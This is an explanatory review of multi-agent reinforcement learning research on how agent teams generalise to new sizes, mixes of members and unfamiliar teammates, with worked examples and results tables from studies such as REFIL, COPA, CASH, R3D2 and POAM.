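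The merged teams still had to train together, but in simulated football, merging greatly reduced the total training needed, even counting the time spent on the sub-tasks. In a cooking game, merged teams did better than IPPO and MAPPO, which learned nothing in any of 16 runs, but worse than QMIX.

Fosong and colleagues identified two causes of failure:

- **Agents explore at the wrong time.** In a simple game called Chainball, four agents jointly choose how to move a ball towards a goal. Even next to the goal, 54% of merged teams ended up preferring a joint action that wasn't the best. In more than half of these cases, no agent could have improved the result by changing its action alone. Random experiments by teammates can push a team into such a trap, because they make the best joint action look unreliable.
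- **Agents forget what they learned.** In the cooking game, the merged team earns nothing until one agent learns to pass a tomato to the other. Meanwhile the entropy bonus keeps pushing both agents towards random behaviour, and they gradually lose their old skills.

Their solution, MEDoE, trains a classifier for each agent that estimates the probability $D_i$ that the current situation resembles its own sub-task and not someone else's. This probability adjusts how the agent learns:

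$$T_i = T_{base}\,\beta_T^{\,1-D_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \alpha_{base}\,\beta_\alpha^{\,1-D_i}, \qquad \kappa_i = \kappa_{base}\,\beta_\kappa^{\,D_i}$$

Here $T_i$ controls how randomly the agent acts, $\alpha_i$ is its entropy bonus, and $\kappa_i$ is the penalty for departing from its old policy. Each $\beta$ is at least 1. If $\beta_\kappa$ is 4, the penalty is four times as large in a situation the agent certainly knows as in one it certainly doesn't. A defender therefore stays closer to its old policy near its own goal and experiments more elsewhere.

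MEDoE beat all the other methods in Chainball and the cooking game. It didn't improve on simple merging in football, where adding randomness to the players' actions mostly stopped them from running in a straight line. It also relies on an expert to divide the task into suitable parts.

Some systems can combine skills without any joint practice. Morales and colleagues train a model only on demonstrations in which agents don't cooperate, and prove that it can still generate every cooperative plan that satisfies the physical conditions its designers have written down. The demonstrations affect only how likely the model is to generate each plan.

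### How many training teams are enough?

Many studies, including *Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks for Flexible Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025), train on a fixed number of teams and then test on unfamiliar ones. This shows whether a method generalises, but not how many training teams it needs. A few studies from 2026 vary the sample of training teams.

The largest of these is *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026). They trained networks on recorded games from one to ten tasks, then tested them on tasks that were not in the training data. The tasks differed in the number of agents and in other ways, such as warehouse layout.

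| Game | Most training tasks | Best improvement on unseen tasks over training on one |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 8 | 5.4 times |
| StarCraft-like combat | 5 | 3.2 times |
| Connecting points on a grid | 10 | 2.9 times |
| Foraging | 5 | 1.3 times |

In the warehouse, more recordings of the same tasks improved performance on those tasks but hardly helped with new ones. Adding more training tasks also tended to stop improving performance on new tasks after a certain point. Hidaoui and colleagues attribute this to the size of the network, and larger networks did perform better on both trained and new tasks. Because the tasks differed in layout as well as team size, five or ten tasks can't be read as the number of teams needed.

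*NeuRIO* (2026) isolates the effect of team size more cleanly, although it estimates robots' relative positions and doesn't choose their actions. It normally trains on simulated teams of three to ten robots. The researchers also trained versions with lower maximum team sizes and tested each version on real robots.

| Largest team in training | Average position error, all tests | Error with ten robots |
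|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35.9 cm | 58.4 cm |
| 5 | 16.3 cm | 18.1 cm |
| 7 | 14.0 cm | 14.6 cm |

Training on teams of up to seven robots was almost as good as training on teams of up to ten. Training on teams of three to five gave most of the benefit, but training only on teams of three did not.

Policies trained on small teams can do better in large teams than policies trained on larger ones. *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents in fleets of either 5 or 20 and tested them in fleets of 1 to 50. An assignment program gives each agent a destination to reach. Agents trained in fleets of 5 did better at every size tested. They completed 74.5% of their tasks alone and 98.4% in fleets of 50, compared with 59.6% and 96.9% for agents trained in fleets of 20.

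The journeys the agents had practised explain this result. In a large fleet, some starting points and destinations rarely go together, presumably because another agent is usually closer. A lone agent has to make those journeys. With the same total experience, smaller fleets play more episodes and cover more of the possible journeys, though training takes longer. In this task, the sample needs to cover the possible journeys, and fleet size matters mainly because it affects which ones the agents practise.

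Training with more varied teammates also has drawbacks. In a StarCraft scenario with up to five agents, Wang and colleagues compared three training set-ups and found that variance was almost always highest in the one with the most combinations of teammates. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* found that rotating teammates' policies during training gave about the same performance as ordinary training but needed more experience. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) found that practising in many environments can prepare agents for new partners better than practising with many partners.

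Hidaoui and colleagues also prove a bound that helps to explain when a small sample is enough. If $z$ is a new task and $z_1, \dots, z_N$ are the training tasks, the loss compared with the best policy for $z$ is at most

$$\varepsilon_{train} + 2L \min_i d(z_i, z)$$

where $\varepsilon_{train}$ is the largest loss on any training task, $d$ measures how much two tasks' rewards and transition probabilities differ, and $L$ limits how quickly any policy's value can change with that distance. Adding a training task lowers the bound for $z$ only if it is closer to $z$ than all the others. A thousand similar teams may therefore help less than five well-chosen ones.

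The bound is useful only if small differences between teams have small effects. Hidaoui and colleagues warn that this may not be true when combinations change a task abruptly, as they do in the ten-station machine.

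## How can one network serve teams of any size and make-up?

A policy can work with an unfamiliar team only if its network accepts that team as input. The network must also make different members behave differently and adjust each member's behavior when its teammates change. Researchers have several ways to build such networks, and most recent systems combine two or more.

### One set of weights for every agent

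With *parameter sharing*, all the agents use copies of one network and act differently only because their inputs differ. Each step of a ten-agent game then gives the network ten agents' experience to learn from, and a new team member can run another copy.

The drawback is that agents with the same input have the same action probabilities. Suppose two predators are in identical situations, and the team earns a reward of 1 only if one goes left and the other right. If each goes left with probability $p$, they succeed with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. Two separate policies could succeed every time. If $n$ agents with identical inputs have to take $n$ different jobs, a shared policy succeeds with probability at most $n!/n^n$, which is 9% for four agents and 0.04% for ten.

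Designers usually add an identity number to each agent's input, so that one shared network can learn to send agent 1 left and agent 2 right. This works for a fixed team, but the number doesn't describe what an agent can do, and a robot that joins later would need a number the network was never trained on.

In the object-collecting game from Takahagi and colleagues, the manager's instructions distinguish the agents from one another. The researchers trained four agents with separate networks, then copied one of those networks to every member of a team of three to eight. Each copy receives a map of its own work region and another of its teammates' regions, so the copies can still spread out. To make the network fit a team of any size, the researchers replaced the $N$ maps of agents' positions, one per agent, with a single map of all nearby agents. This cut the number of maps of an agent's surroundings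 from $N+2$ to three.

### Attention over a set of teammates

A combined map suits agents on a grid. *Attention* is more general, and can take in any list of teammates, opponents and objects. The network first turns each of these entities into a list of features. From the features of agent $i$ it computes a query $q_i$, and from those of every entity $j$ a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The output for agent $i$ is a weighted average of the values:

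$$h_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i^\top k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. Suppose a predator has three teammates, for which the exponents are 2, 1 and 0, and the values are just their strengths, 3, 1 and 1. The weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the output is 2.33. If a teammate of strength 2 joins with an exponent of 1, the weights become 0.53, 0.20, 0.07 and, for the newcomer, 0.20, and the output becomes 2.27. The newcomer adds a term to each sum, but the network needs no new parameters.

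A network's output can also have the wrong size. In *StarCraft II*, each enemy unit is a separate target, so the number of possible actions depends on the size of the enemy army. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review, describes UPDeT, a model that treats both observations and actions as sets of entities, which lets one network handle armies of different sizes.

Some systems summarise the team more simply. *PLATO* (2026) uses the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of each feature. For strengths (1, 1, 1, 3) these are 1.5, 0.75, 1 and 3. A network given only these four numbers can't distinguish a team with strengths (1, 3) from one with strengths (1, 1, 3, 3), though the second is twice as large. Attention can't distinguish them either if members of equal strength also match in every other feature, because its weights always add up to one. Designers can add team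 size as another input, but teams larger than those in training then give the network values it hasn't been trained on.

### Treating reordered teams as one

The sums in an attention layer don't depend on the order of the teammates. *Centralized Permutation Equivariant Policy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of symmetry. A function $f$ is *invariant* if $f(\sigma \cdot x) = f(x)$ for every reordering $\sigma$ of the agents, and *equivariant* if $f(\sigma \cdot x) = \sigma \cdot f(x)$. An estimate of the team's value should be invariant when the agents are interchangeable. A list of their actions should be equivariant, so that if two predators swap places in the input, their actions swap places in the output.

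*SPECTra* (2025) points out that without such symmetry the number of possible inputs grows very fast. Ten different agents, for example, can appear in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. Symmetry saves less when some members are alike. With ten types and teams of ten, it cuts the number of inputs by a factor of about 108,000, but the network still has to generalise across the remaining 92,378 mixes without its help.

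A network can also easily lose the symmetry by accident. The transformer (a network built from attention layers) in *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough* (2026) adds identity and position labels to each agent's input, so it has to learn to ignore order. The paper tests whether it has learned this by shuffling the agents and then returning each action to the agent it belongs to. A policy that always chose the same action would pass this test perfectly, even if it played badly.

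### Practising in random groups

In football, an attacker who has broken through the defence has only the goalkeeper to beat, whether the game is five-a-side or eleven-a-side. Iqbal, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Randomized Entity-wise Factorization for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* to motivate REFIL, a method that trains agents to recognise situations that recur across different teams.

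REFIL adds attention to QMIX, the method that combines agents' values in a mixing network. In each training episode it splits all the entities at random into two groups. The network then computes three values for each agent's action: the usual one, $Q^a$, from everything the agent observes; $Q^a_I$, from its own group only; and $Q^a_O$, from the other group only. A mask produces the last two by setting the attention weights of the hidden entities to zero. The mixing network combines these $2n$ partial values into a second estimate of the team's return. Training then minimises

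$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_Q + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_Q$ is the error of the ordinary estimate and $\mathcal{L}_{aux}$ is the error of the one built from groups. When the agents play, they use only the ordinary values.

The predator game has eight entities, four predators and four prey. When REFIL draws groups, two particular predators and one particular prey would form a group by themselves in 1 of 252 episodes on average. Training takes many thousands of episodes, so the network would often have to estimate what those two predators can achieve with that prey, regardless of what else is on the grid.

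Iqbal and colleagues tested the idea in a game where eight agents move around a ring of six cells and have to gather with the others of their colour. Each agent can safely ignore the other colour. Splitting the entities by colour, the correct grouping for this game, did not perform significantly better than plain attention, but splitting them at random did. Random splits within each colour performed best. The benefit therefore seems to come largely from the variety of the groups.

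In StarCraft battles with three to eight units on each side, Iqbal and colleagues found that REFIL beat plain attention, and that averaging the entities instead of using attention worked poorly. Training only on the groups, with $\lambda = 1$, taught the agents nothing useful. The test armies came from the same range as the training armies, so the results show that REFIL learns better across many teams, but not that it can handle new ones.

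### A coach that observes the whole team

None of this helps an agent that can't observe its teammates. *Coach-Player Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Team Composition* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example. Each agent either volunteers for a task or doesn't, and the reward is the skill of the best volunteer, plus one, minus the number of volunteers. If the agents have skills 2 and 3, the team earns 3 when only the agent of skill 3 volunteers and 2 when both do. If an agent of skill 1 replaces the agent of skill 3, the agent of skill 2 should now volunteer, but it has no reason to until it learns of the change.

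The COPA method adds a coach that observes everything. Every few steps, the coach sends each player a list of numbers, called a strategy, and the player chooses its actions using its own observations and the latest strategy. The coach and the players use attention, so neither needs a fixed team size. They learn together from the shared reward. An extra training objective favours strategies that an observer could identify from what the player does next, which discourages players from ignoring the coach.

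To save communication, the coach can send a new strategy only if it differs from the old one by at least a distance $\beta$. Liu and colleagues prove that the value lost relative to the best possible policy is at most

$$\frac{2(n\eta\beta + \kappa)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\eta$ limits how strongly the team's value depends on a player's strategy and $\kappa$ is the largest error in the learned values. For a fixed threshold $\beta$, the bound grows with the number of players $n$.

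A coach needs a view of the whole environment and a working communication channel to every agent. Akman and Kucharski use a similar central module, but only during training. It has a fixed number of learned queries, which attend to all the agents' observations and compress them into a summary whose size doesn't depend on the team. Each agent's features then attend to this summary to produce a context specific to that agent. The agent's own network learns to predict this context from the agent's past and current observations, and after training the agent acts on the prediction. The agents then don't need to communicate, but each can recover only the information that its own observations reveal. For example, an agent may not be able to tell that a teammate out of sight has dropped out.

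### Passing on capabilities

COPA's coach receives each player's capabilities along with its other inputs. Robots can also share their capabilities with one another. Howell and colleagues add each robot's capability vector to its observations and feed the result to a *graph network*, in which every robot is a node. At each layer, a node combines its own features with those its neighbours send. All nodes use the same weights, so the number of neighbours can vary.

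The researchers compared five designs, which separate the effect of knowing capabilities from the effect of communicating:

| Design | Each robot's own input | What robots send one another |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, plain network | Observations and identity number | Nothing |
| Identity, graph network | Observations and identity number | Observations and identity numbers |
| Capability, plain network | Observations and own capabilities | Nothing |
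| Capability, graph network | Observations and own capabilities | Observations only |
| Shared capability, graph network | Observations and own capabilities | Observations and capabilities |

### Weights that depend on the team

A very simple network may be unable to produce the right behaviour even when its input includes the agents' capabilities. Suppose the stronger of two predators should move towards a prey, and the weaker should move the other way to leave the stronger one room. Let $x$ be 1 if the prey is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. Each predator moves right if the network gives it a positive score and left if the score is negative. Let $\Delta$ be a predator's strength minus its partner's. With strengths 3 and 1, $\Delta$ is 2 for the stronger predator and −2 for the weaker.

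If a single layer receives both numbers, its score is $ax + b\Delta + e$. When the prey is on the right, the score has to rise for the stronger predator and fall for the weaker one. No choice of weights works for both, because the first requires a positive $a$ and the second a negative $a$.

A *hypernetwork* is a network that outputs the weights of another network. If the hypernetwork sets $a = \Delta$ and leaves out the other terms, the scores are $2x$ and $-2x$, so the two predators move in opposite directions. Both predators share the same hypernetwork, so neither needs its own training run. If a predator of strength 4 replaces the weaker one, $\Delta$ becomes −1 for the predator of strength 3, which then makes way for the new predator.

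An ordinary network with more layers can represent the same behaviour as a hypernetwork, but the hypernetwork multiplies observations by capabilities directly, which may make the relationship easier to learn. Both networks need to train on varied teams to learn what the capability numbers mean.

Fu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *CASH*, apply this to robot teams. (The name stands for capability-aware shared hypernetworks.) For robot $i$ with observation $o_i$, capabilities $c_i$ and teammates' capabilities $c_{-i}$, the calculation has three steps:

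$$z_i = f_\psi(o_i), \qquad \theta_i = h_\phi(o_i, c_i, c_{-i}), \qquad a_i = g_{\theta_i}(z_i)$$

The encoder $f_\psi$ summarises what the robot has observed, the hypernetwork $h_\phi$ generates the weights $\theta_i$, and a small decoder uses those weights to choose the action. Training adjusts only $\psi$ and $\phi$, which all the robots share. The hypernetwork regenerates $\theta_i$ at every step, so the weights can change if a robot's capabilities change during a task.

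Hypernetworks can be hard to train. In most tests, CASH learned much less well without layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network on a similar scale. With it, CASH did marginally better than separate networks trained for one fixed team, and used far fewer parameters. Robots with separate networks behaved more differently from one another but did not get a higher return, so sharing parameters did not make the robots too alike, at least in these tasks.

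### Describing the team in words

Another option is to describe the situation in text, which can grow or shrink without changing its format. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) does this for the card game Hanabi. Its agent, R3D2, receives a short text that lists the remaining hints and lives, the cards on the table, the other players' hands and what the player knows about its own. An extra player adds another hand to this text, whereas the usual input is a long string of bits whose layout changes with the number of players.

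The number of possible actions changes too. A player can give ten different hints to each partner, one for each colour and rank, so there are ten hints in a two-player game and 40 with five players. R3D2 also reads each action as text and scores it by

$$Q(s,a) = f(s)^\top g(a)$$

where $f$ turns the situation into a list of numbers and $g$ does the same for an action. The network can therefore score any number of actions, although it has to process each one separately. Both parts use a small language model that had already learned from ordinary text, and R3D2 learned significantly faster with this head start than without it.

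### Results with new team sizes

Liu and colleagues' main test is a game in which agents collect three kinds of resource and intercept an occasional invader. The researchers trained on teams of two to four agents, then tested on larger teams and on teams that gained or lost a member every 8 to 12 steps. Scores are average rewards per game across five trained models for each learning method.

| Method | Frequency of global information | Five agents | Six agents | Two to six, changing |
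|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFIL | Never | 90.5 | 109.3 | 61.5 |
| Attention alone | Never | 96.9 | 115.1 | 66.2 |
| Attention alone | Every step | 157.4 | 179.6 | 114.3 |
| COPA | 25% of steps | 175.6 | 203.2 | 124.9 |
| COPA, fewer messages | 13% | 168.8 | 195.4 | 120.0 |
| COPA, very few messages | 4% | 109.4 | 130.6 | 80.6 |
| Hand-written greedy rule | | 115.3 | 142.4 | 71.6 |

REFIL did slightly worse than attention alone, so its advantage in StarCraft didn't carry over to this game. Both did worse than a simple rule that sends each agent to the resource it collects best, though that rule seems to need a view of the whole map. COPA also beat agents that received the whole map at every step, so information alone doesn't explain its success. The coach may help by keeping each agent on one plan for several steps, since sending strategies every fourth step worked better than sending them every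 second step. In a separate firefighting game, agents with a full view did worse than those with a limited one, and COPA beat both.

The agents' speeds and collecting skills also took values that had not occurred in training, so this test didn't isolate the effect of team size. Liu and colleagues didn't train any teams of five or six from scratch, so we don't know how much performance was lost by not retraining. They also ran a harder version of the StarCraft battles, with three to eight units scattered in small groups. COPA won 26% of battles with one mix of units and 12% with another, while REFIL won 13% and 6%.

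Takahagi and colleagues compared teams using copied policies with teams of the same size trained from scratch. When they copied a policy trained in a team of four to three agents, the team earned more reward on average than the one trained from scratch. Teams of four and five with the copied policy did slightly worse than those trained from scratch. Since the team of four was the same size as in training, its loss must come from giving every agent the same policy, which may also explain some of the loss with five. When they trained the best of the copied policies further, the teams outperformed those trained from scratch and needed up to 90% fewer episodes. For teams of six and eight, they checked only that agents kept to their assigned regions, because training teams of that size for comparison would have taken too much computing.

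Fu and colleagues trained with four robots, then tested with twelve robots and twice as much work. Each robot received information about only its three nearest teammates, so the size of its input stayed the same.

| Design | Material delivered | Prey captured |
|---|---|---|
| No capability information | 45% | 67% |
| Capabilities added to the input | 32% | 58% |
| CASH | 67% | 68% |

Adding capabilities to the input of an ordinary network gave worse results than leaving them out. CASH was clearly better on average at delivering material but hardly better at catching prey. Even CASH left a third of the material undelivered, although there was less work per robot than in training. Success also varied greatly between runs.

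In Hanabi, Sudhakar and colleagues mixed players trained for one team size with players trained for another. R3D2 agents generally transferred well, and those trained in larger games were more capable overall than those trained in smaller ones. A version that received text but had a fixed list of actions transferred less well, especially to games with fewer actions. Every test included at least one player trained for the size being played, so the results don't show how a whole team would do at an unfamiliar size. The researchers also trained one network on games with two to five players. It played competitively at each of those sizes with no more training than each single-size network received, though it had trained on all of them.

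### Results with new mixes of familiar members

Howell and colleagues trained on five teams of four robots. If all 20 robots differ, they could form 4,845 teams of four, so training covered about 0.1% of them. The researchers then tested 100 new combinations of the same robots, in teams of three, four and five. The teams of three and five were also new in size.

Identity numbers worked about as well as capabilities on the five training teams, but on the new teams, every design that used capabilities did better than those that used identity numbers, at all three sizes. A network can learn that robot 7 usually fetches timber in its training team without learning that robot 7 is good at carrying timber, and fetching timber may be the wrong job for robot 7 in a different team.

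Whether robots need to communicate their capabilities depends on the task. In a task where robots carried timber and concrete to a building site, the best design was the plain network in which each robot used only its own capabilities. Each robot could observe how much material the site still needed, so it could respond to its teammates' work without knowing anything about them. Because the network's input included nothing about teammates, it was also easy to use in larger teams. The advantage of using capabilities over identity numbers persisted in this task with 8, 10 and 15 robots.

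In the other task, the robots had to spread out while keeping their sensing areas connected. The right distance between two robots depends on both their sensing ranges, and here the design in which robots communicated their capabilities was best at every team size.

### Results with new types of member

A new robot may have capabilities between the values seen in training, outside that range, or of a kind that never appeared in training. Howell and colleagues tested robots with new carrying capacities and sensing ranges. In each task, the capability designs ranked in the same order as before. Robots did best without sharing capabilities when carrying materials, and best with sharing when forming a network. Howell and colleagues couldn't test identity numbers, since a new robot has none.

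Fu and colleagues tested outside the training range. In one task, three robots with different speeds and water capacities put out two fires. In the other, four robots mined two materials. The table gives success rates for CASH and for an ordinary network with capabilities added to its input. The imitation learners copied an expert instead of learning from rewards.

| Task and training method | Familiar robots: ordinary | Familiar robots: CASH | New robots: ordinary | New robots: CASH |
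|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting, QMIX | 97% | 96% | 56% | 67% |
| Firefighting, MAPPO | 71% | 71% | 43% | 68% |
| Firefighting, imitation | 17% | 100% | 8% | 92% |
| Mining, QMIX | 98% | 100% | 83% | 88% |
| Mining, MAPPO | 100% | 98% | 74% | 83% |
| Mining, imitation | 35% | 88% | 30% | 83% |

When trained with QMIX or MAPPO, the two designs did about equally well with familiar robots, but CASH was 5 to 25 percentage points ahead with new ones. This is encouraging because capability information slightly hurt Mahajan and colleagues' predators when a new strength appeared, but the smaller gains are well within the variation between training runs. When trained by imitation, CASH was already far ahead with familiar robots, and both designs lost similar amounts when the robots changed, so its lead with new robots reflects better learning in general.

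The new mining teams should also have had an easier job. Three of their four robots could carry twice as much as any robot in training and the fourth half as much, so the team as a whole could carry about 63% more. Success rates still fell in every case but one, the CASH robots trained by imitation losing 5 points and the QMIX ones 12. (The exception was an imitation learner without capability information, which almost never succeeded with either.)

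New robots were harder to handle in larger teams. When Fu and colleagues trained teams of twelve to fight fires, CASH succeeded with familiar robots 97% of the time using QMIX and 100% using MAPPO. With new robots, those rates fell to 33% and 54%. In mining with MAPPO, CASH succeeded 71% of the time with new robots, compared with 90% for a network with no capability information.

Capabilities can also change during a task. In one test, a randomly chosen robot lost 75% of its speed halfway through a delivery. The average reward fell from 14.84 to 11.74 with CASH and from 12.94 to 9.84 with the ordinary network that received capabilities. Fu and colleagues attribute CASH's higher score to a better understanding of capabilities, but both designs lost 3.1 points, so the damage did not change CASH's lead. In the prey-catching task, where the damaged robot lost sensing or capture range, CASH again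 scored higher, but it lost 19 points while the ordinary network lost 10.

These capability-based networks cannot use a kind of capability they have no input for. If a flying robot joined a team trained only with speeds and payloads, its vector would have no entry for flight, and the shared policy would treat it as a ground vehicle. Fu and colleagues suggest that large reasoning models might handle such a robot because they have learned from far more varied data.

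## What if the teammates are strangers whose abilities must be inferred?

A network that takes capabilities as input is useful only if someone can supply the numbers. A rescue robot that meets another company's drone may not know how fast the drone flies, how much it can carry or what habits it has. Peter Stone and colleagues named this problem *ad hoc teamwork* in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010). An agent has to cooperate with competent but unfamiliar teammates without agreeing on anything in advance. Its designer controls only that agent, and the others share its goal or at least don't work against it. Cross-play in Hanabi tests something similar, but an ad hoc agent may also adapt to its partners as it gets to know them.

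### How strangers multiply the possible teams

Suppose that any teammate may follow one of $K$ policies. A learner in a team of $n$ has $n-1$ partners, so the stars-and-bars formula gives the number of different groups it could face:

$$\binom{K+n-2}{n-1}$$

For example, predators may have strength 1, 2 or 3, and each may have one of four habits for choosing which prey to chase. That makes 12 kinds of stranger. In a team of four, the learner's three partners can form 364 different groups, compared with 10 if only their strengths mattered.

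| Kinds of stranger | Team of 2 | Team of 4 | Team of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 55 |
| 12 | 12 | 364 | 167,960 |
| 80 | 80 | 88,560 | 5.7 × 10¹¹ |

In a team of two, the agent has only one teammate, so there are only as many possible groups as there are kinds of stranger. Many experiments use teams of two, so they show whether an agent can handle an unfamiliar partner but not a group of them.

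### Working out what a partner is like

An agent can learn about a partner by watching it. Suppose a partner is equally likely to be bold or cautious. A bold predator next to a large prey attacks at once 80% of the time, and a cautious one does so 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the partner is bold is 80% after one immediate attack and 94% after two.

According to *PADiff* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), early methods started from a fixed list of partner types, inferred which type a partner belonged to, and switched to a policy prepared for that type. They struggled with partners that didn't fit any type on the list.

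Inference can avoid some of the growth in the number of groups. If each partner's actions reveal its own type, a learner with three partners can keep 12 probabilities per partner, 36 in total, instead of one for each of the 364 groups. But it still needs to know how to play with whichever group it identifies.

Later methods replace the list with a network that compresses a partner's behaviour into a few numbers, which the policy receives as input. Chan and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning still tends to settle on one dominant way of cooperating. To keep several ways available, they use a diffusion model, which builds an action by gradually removing noise. They report an average gain of 35% over earlier methods in three games. However, an agent can treat partners differently without a varied distribution of actions, as long as its policy distinguishes between them. For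 example, a footballer can always pass when playing with one teammate and always shoot when playing with another.

*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that infers what its partner can do. The two tidy a flat together, and the partner may lack some of 20 abilities, such as picking up a plate, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations. After each task, the robot samples some of these combinations and works out the plan the pair would follow with each one. It keeps the combinations whose plans resemble what happened. If 36 of the 40 it has kept include the ability to pick up plates, it estimates a 90% probability that the partner has that ability. It then uses its estimates to plan the next task, which can be quite different from the last.

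In 20 runs, the estimates were almost perfect after five tasks. The share of actions the partner had to correct fell from about 75% to below 30% with a more capable partner, and to below 5% with a less capable one. But the simulated partner was unusually helpful. It knew what both of them could do, planned optimally, and overruled the robot whenever their plans conflicted. The estimates were less accurate in the cooking game Overcooked, where many plans work equally well. People don't always follow the best plan, so the researchers also compared each game with several plausible plans, which substantially improved the estimates on 225 recorded games from 15 people.

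Tisnikar and colleagues' robot has only one partner. With three, it would have to estimate 60 abilities, which have about 10¹⁸ possible combinations. It couldn't simply treat the partners separately, because what each one does in the best plan depends on what the others can do.

### Training partners that stand for many others

An agent can also prepare for strangers by training with a varied population. The population can be small if many strangers call for the same response. If the 12 kinds of predator call for only four different responses, four training partners may be enough, and the number of different groups of three falls from 364 to 20. (This works only if two partners that are interchangeable in a pair are also interchangeable in a larger group, which isn't always true.)

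The simplest way to create a population of partners is *fictitious co-play* (FCP), which trains several teams from different random seeds and saves copies from earlier in training, when they were less skilled. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) ran ten seeds and saved five copies from each, which gave 50 candidate partners for each kitchen in their cooking game. Different seeds may produce similar behaviour, so an agent may not need a different response to each of the 50 partners.

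*Best-response diversity*, or BRDiv, aims to find partners that require different responses. It trains each partner alongside a *best response*, a policy that plays as well as possible with that partner. It rewards a partner for scoring well with its own best response and penalises it for scoring well with the others'. Suppose the best response to partner A scores 20 with A. If it also scores 19 with partner B, B adds little to the population. If it scores only 3, B probably requires a different response.

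But a partner can meet this objective by recognising a stranger and refusing to cooperate. Training with such saboteurs doesn't prepare an agent for real teammates. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark for ad hoc teamwork, includes a method called CoMeDi that tries to prevent this sabotage. CoMeDi also starts some training from situations that arise when partners with different conventions play together, and rewards the partner for cooperating from there.

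### Adding up individuals and pairs

In an *open* team, members come and go during a task. Arrasy Rahman and colleagues developed *graph-based policy learning* (2021) for a single learner in such a team. Each member is a point in a graph, and lines connect every pair. One network infers each member's type from its behaviour, another predicts its next action, and a third estimates the team's future return as a sum:

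$$Q(s, \mathbf{u}) = \sum_{j} Q_j(s, u^j) + \sum_{j<k} Q_{jk}(s, u^j, u^k)$$

The first sum has a value for each member's action, and the second has a value for each pair's actions. With six actions per member, a team of ten needs 60 individual values and 1,620 pair values per state, compared with about 60 million values for all the joint actions. The method doesn't need a separate value function for every team, because a departing member's terms drop out of the sums and the same networks compute a new member's values from its inferred type.

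The learner can't choose its partners' actions, so it averages over what they are likely to do. Suppose attacking has an individual value of −0.1, and the pair value with one partner is 1 if both attack and 0 otherwise. If that partner attacks with probability 0.7, attacking is worth −0.1 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.6 to the learner.

A sum of individual and pair values cannot exactly reproduce a reward that depends on three members acting together, such as the reward for capturing a health-3 prey with three predators of strength 1. Adding a value for every group of three would solve this, but a team of ten has 120 such groups, each with 216 combinations of actions.

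### Several trained agents among strangers

A company might send several of its robots to work with someone else's. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) studies teams in which the designer trains $N$ of the members and the rest are strangers. Both $N$ and the strangers can change from game to game.

Copying a good solo learner $N$ times isn't enough. In one of their examples, three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. Each stranger chooses 1 a third of the time. A lone learner with two strangers wins 4/9 of the time whatever it does. Two copies of the same policy with one stranger also win at most 4/9 of the time. But if one trained agent always chooses 1 and the other always 0, they win whenever the stranger chooses 0, which is 2/3 of the time.

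When Wang and colleagues ran this game, pairs of agents that had trained together won 65% of rounds, while pairs that had each trained as the only learner won 30%. For an agent training as the only learner, every policy was equally good, so training did not favor the one that works best when both agents use it.

Those agents used the researchers' own method, POAM (policy optimization with agent modelling), which builds on IPPO. Each trained agent has a network that compresses its past observations and actions into a list of numbers $e_i$. During training, two further networks use this list to predict what the agent's teammates are observing and doing. Training minimises

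$$\left\|\hat{o}_{-i} - o_{-i}\right\|^2 - \log p(a_{-i} \mid e_i)$$

where $o_{-i}$ and $a_{-i}$ are the teammates' actual observations and actions, and $\hat{o}_{-i}$ is the prediction of what they observe. If the network gives a teammate's actual action a probability of 50%, that action adds 0.69 to the loss. At 90%, it adds 0.11. To predict well, the list has to capture how the teammates behave.

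The agent then chooses its actions based on its latest observation and this list. It uses the prediction networks only during training, so afterwards it doesn't need access to what its teammates observe. All the trained agents share one policy, and identity numbers let them take different roles. The policy learns only from the trained agents' experience, but the network that estimates future returns also learns from the strangers' experience, which helps early on, when the strangers are better players.

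Wang and colleagues tested POAM in five tasks with teams of three, five, eight or ten. In one task, three predators chase a prey and earn a point for every step in which at least two of them touch it. The other four are *StarCraft II* battles in which the agents are outnumbered. The strangers came from teams trained with VDN, QMIX, IPPO, MAPPO and independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns the values of its own actions.

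They compared POAM with three alternatives, training everything for 20 million steps:

| Alternative | Difference from POAM |
|---|---|
| Best ordinary team | Trains only with its own members, using the best of the five standard algorithms for each task |
| Solo-trained POAM | Trains as the only learner, then plays as several copies |
| IPPO with strangers | Trains in the same mixed teams, but doesn't predict teammates' behaviour |

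The ordinary teams and the solo-trained copies did well in some tasks and badly in others. The copies also got worse as more of them joined a team. IPPO with strangers came closest to POAM. POAM scored higher in the three tasks with teams of three or five, but the two scored about the same with eight and ten agents. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training in mixed teams, which both methods do. Predicting teammates' behaviour gives an agent no new information, although it can make learning faster.

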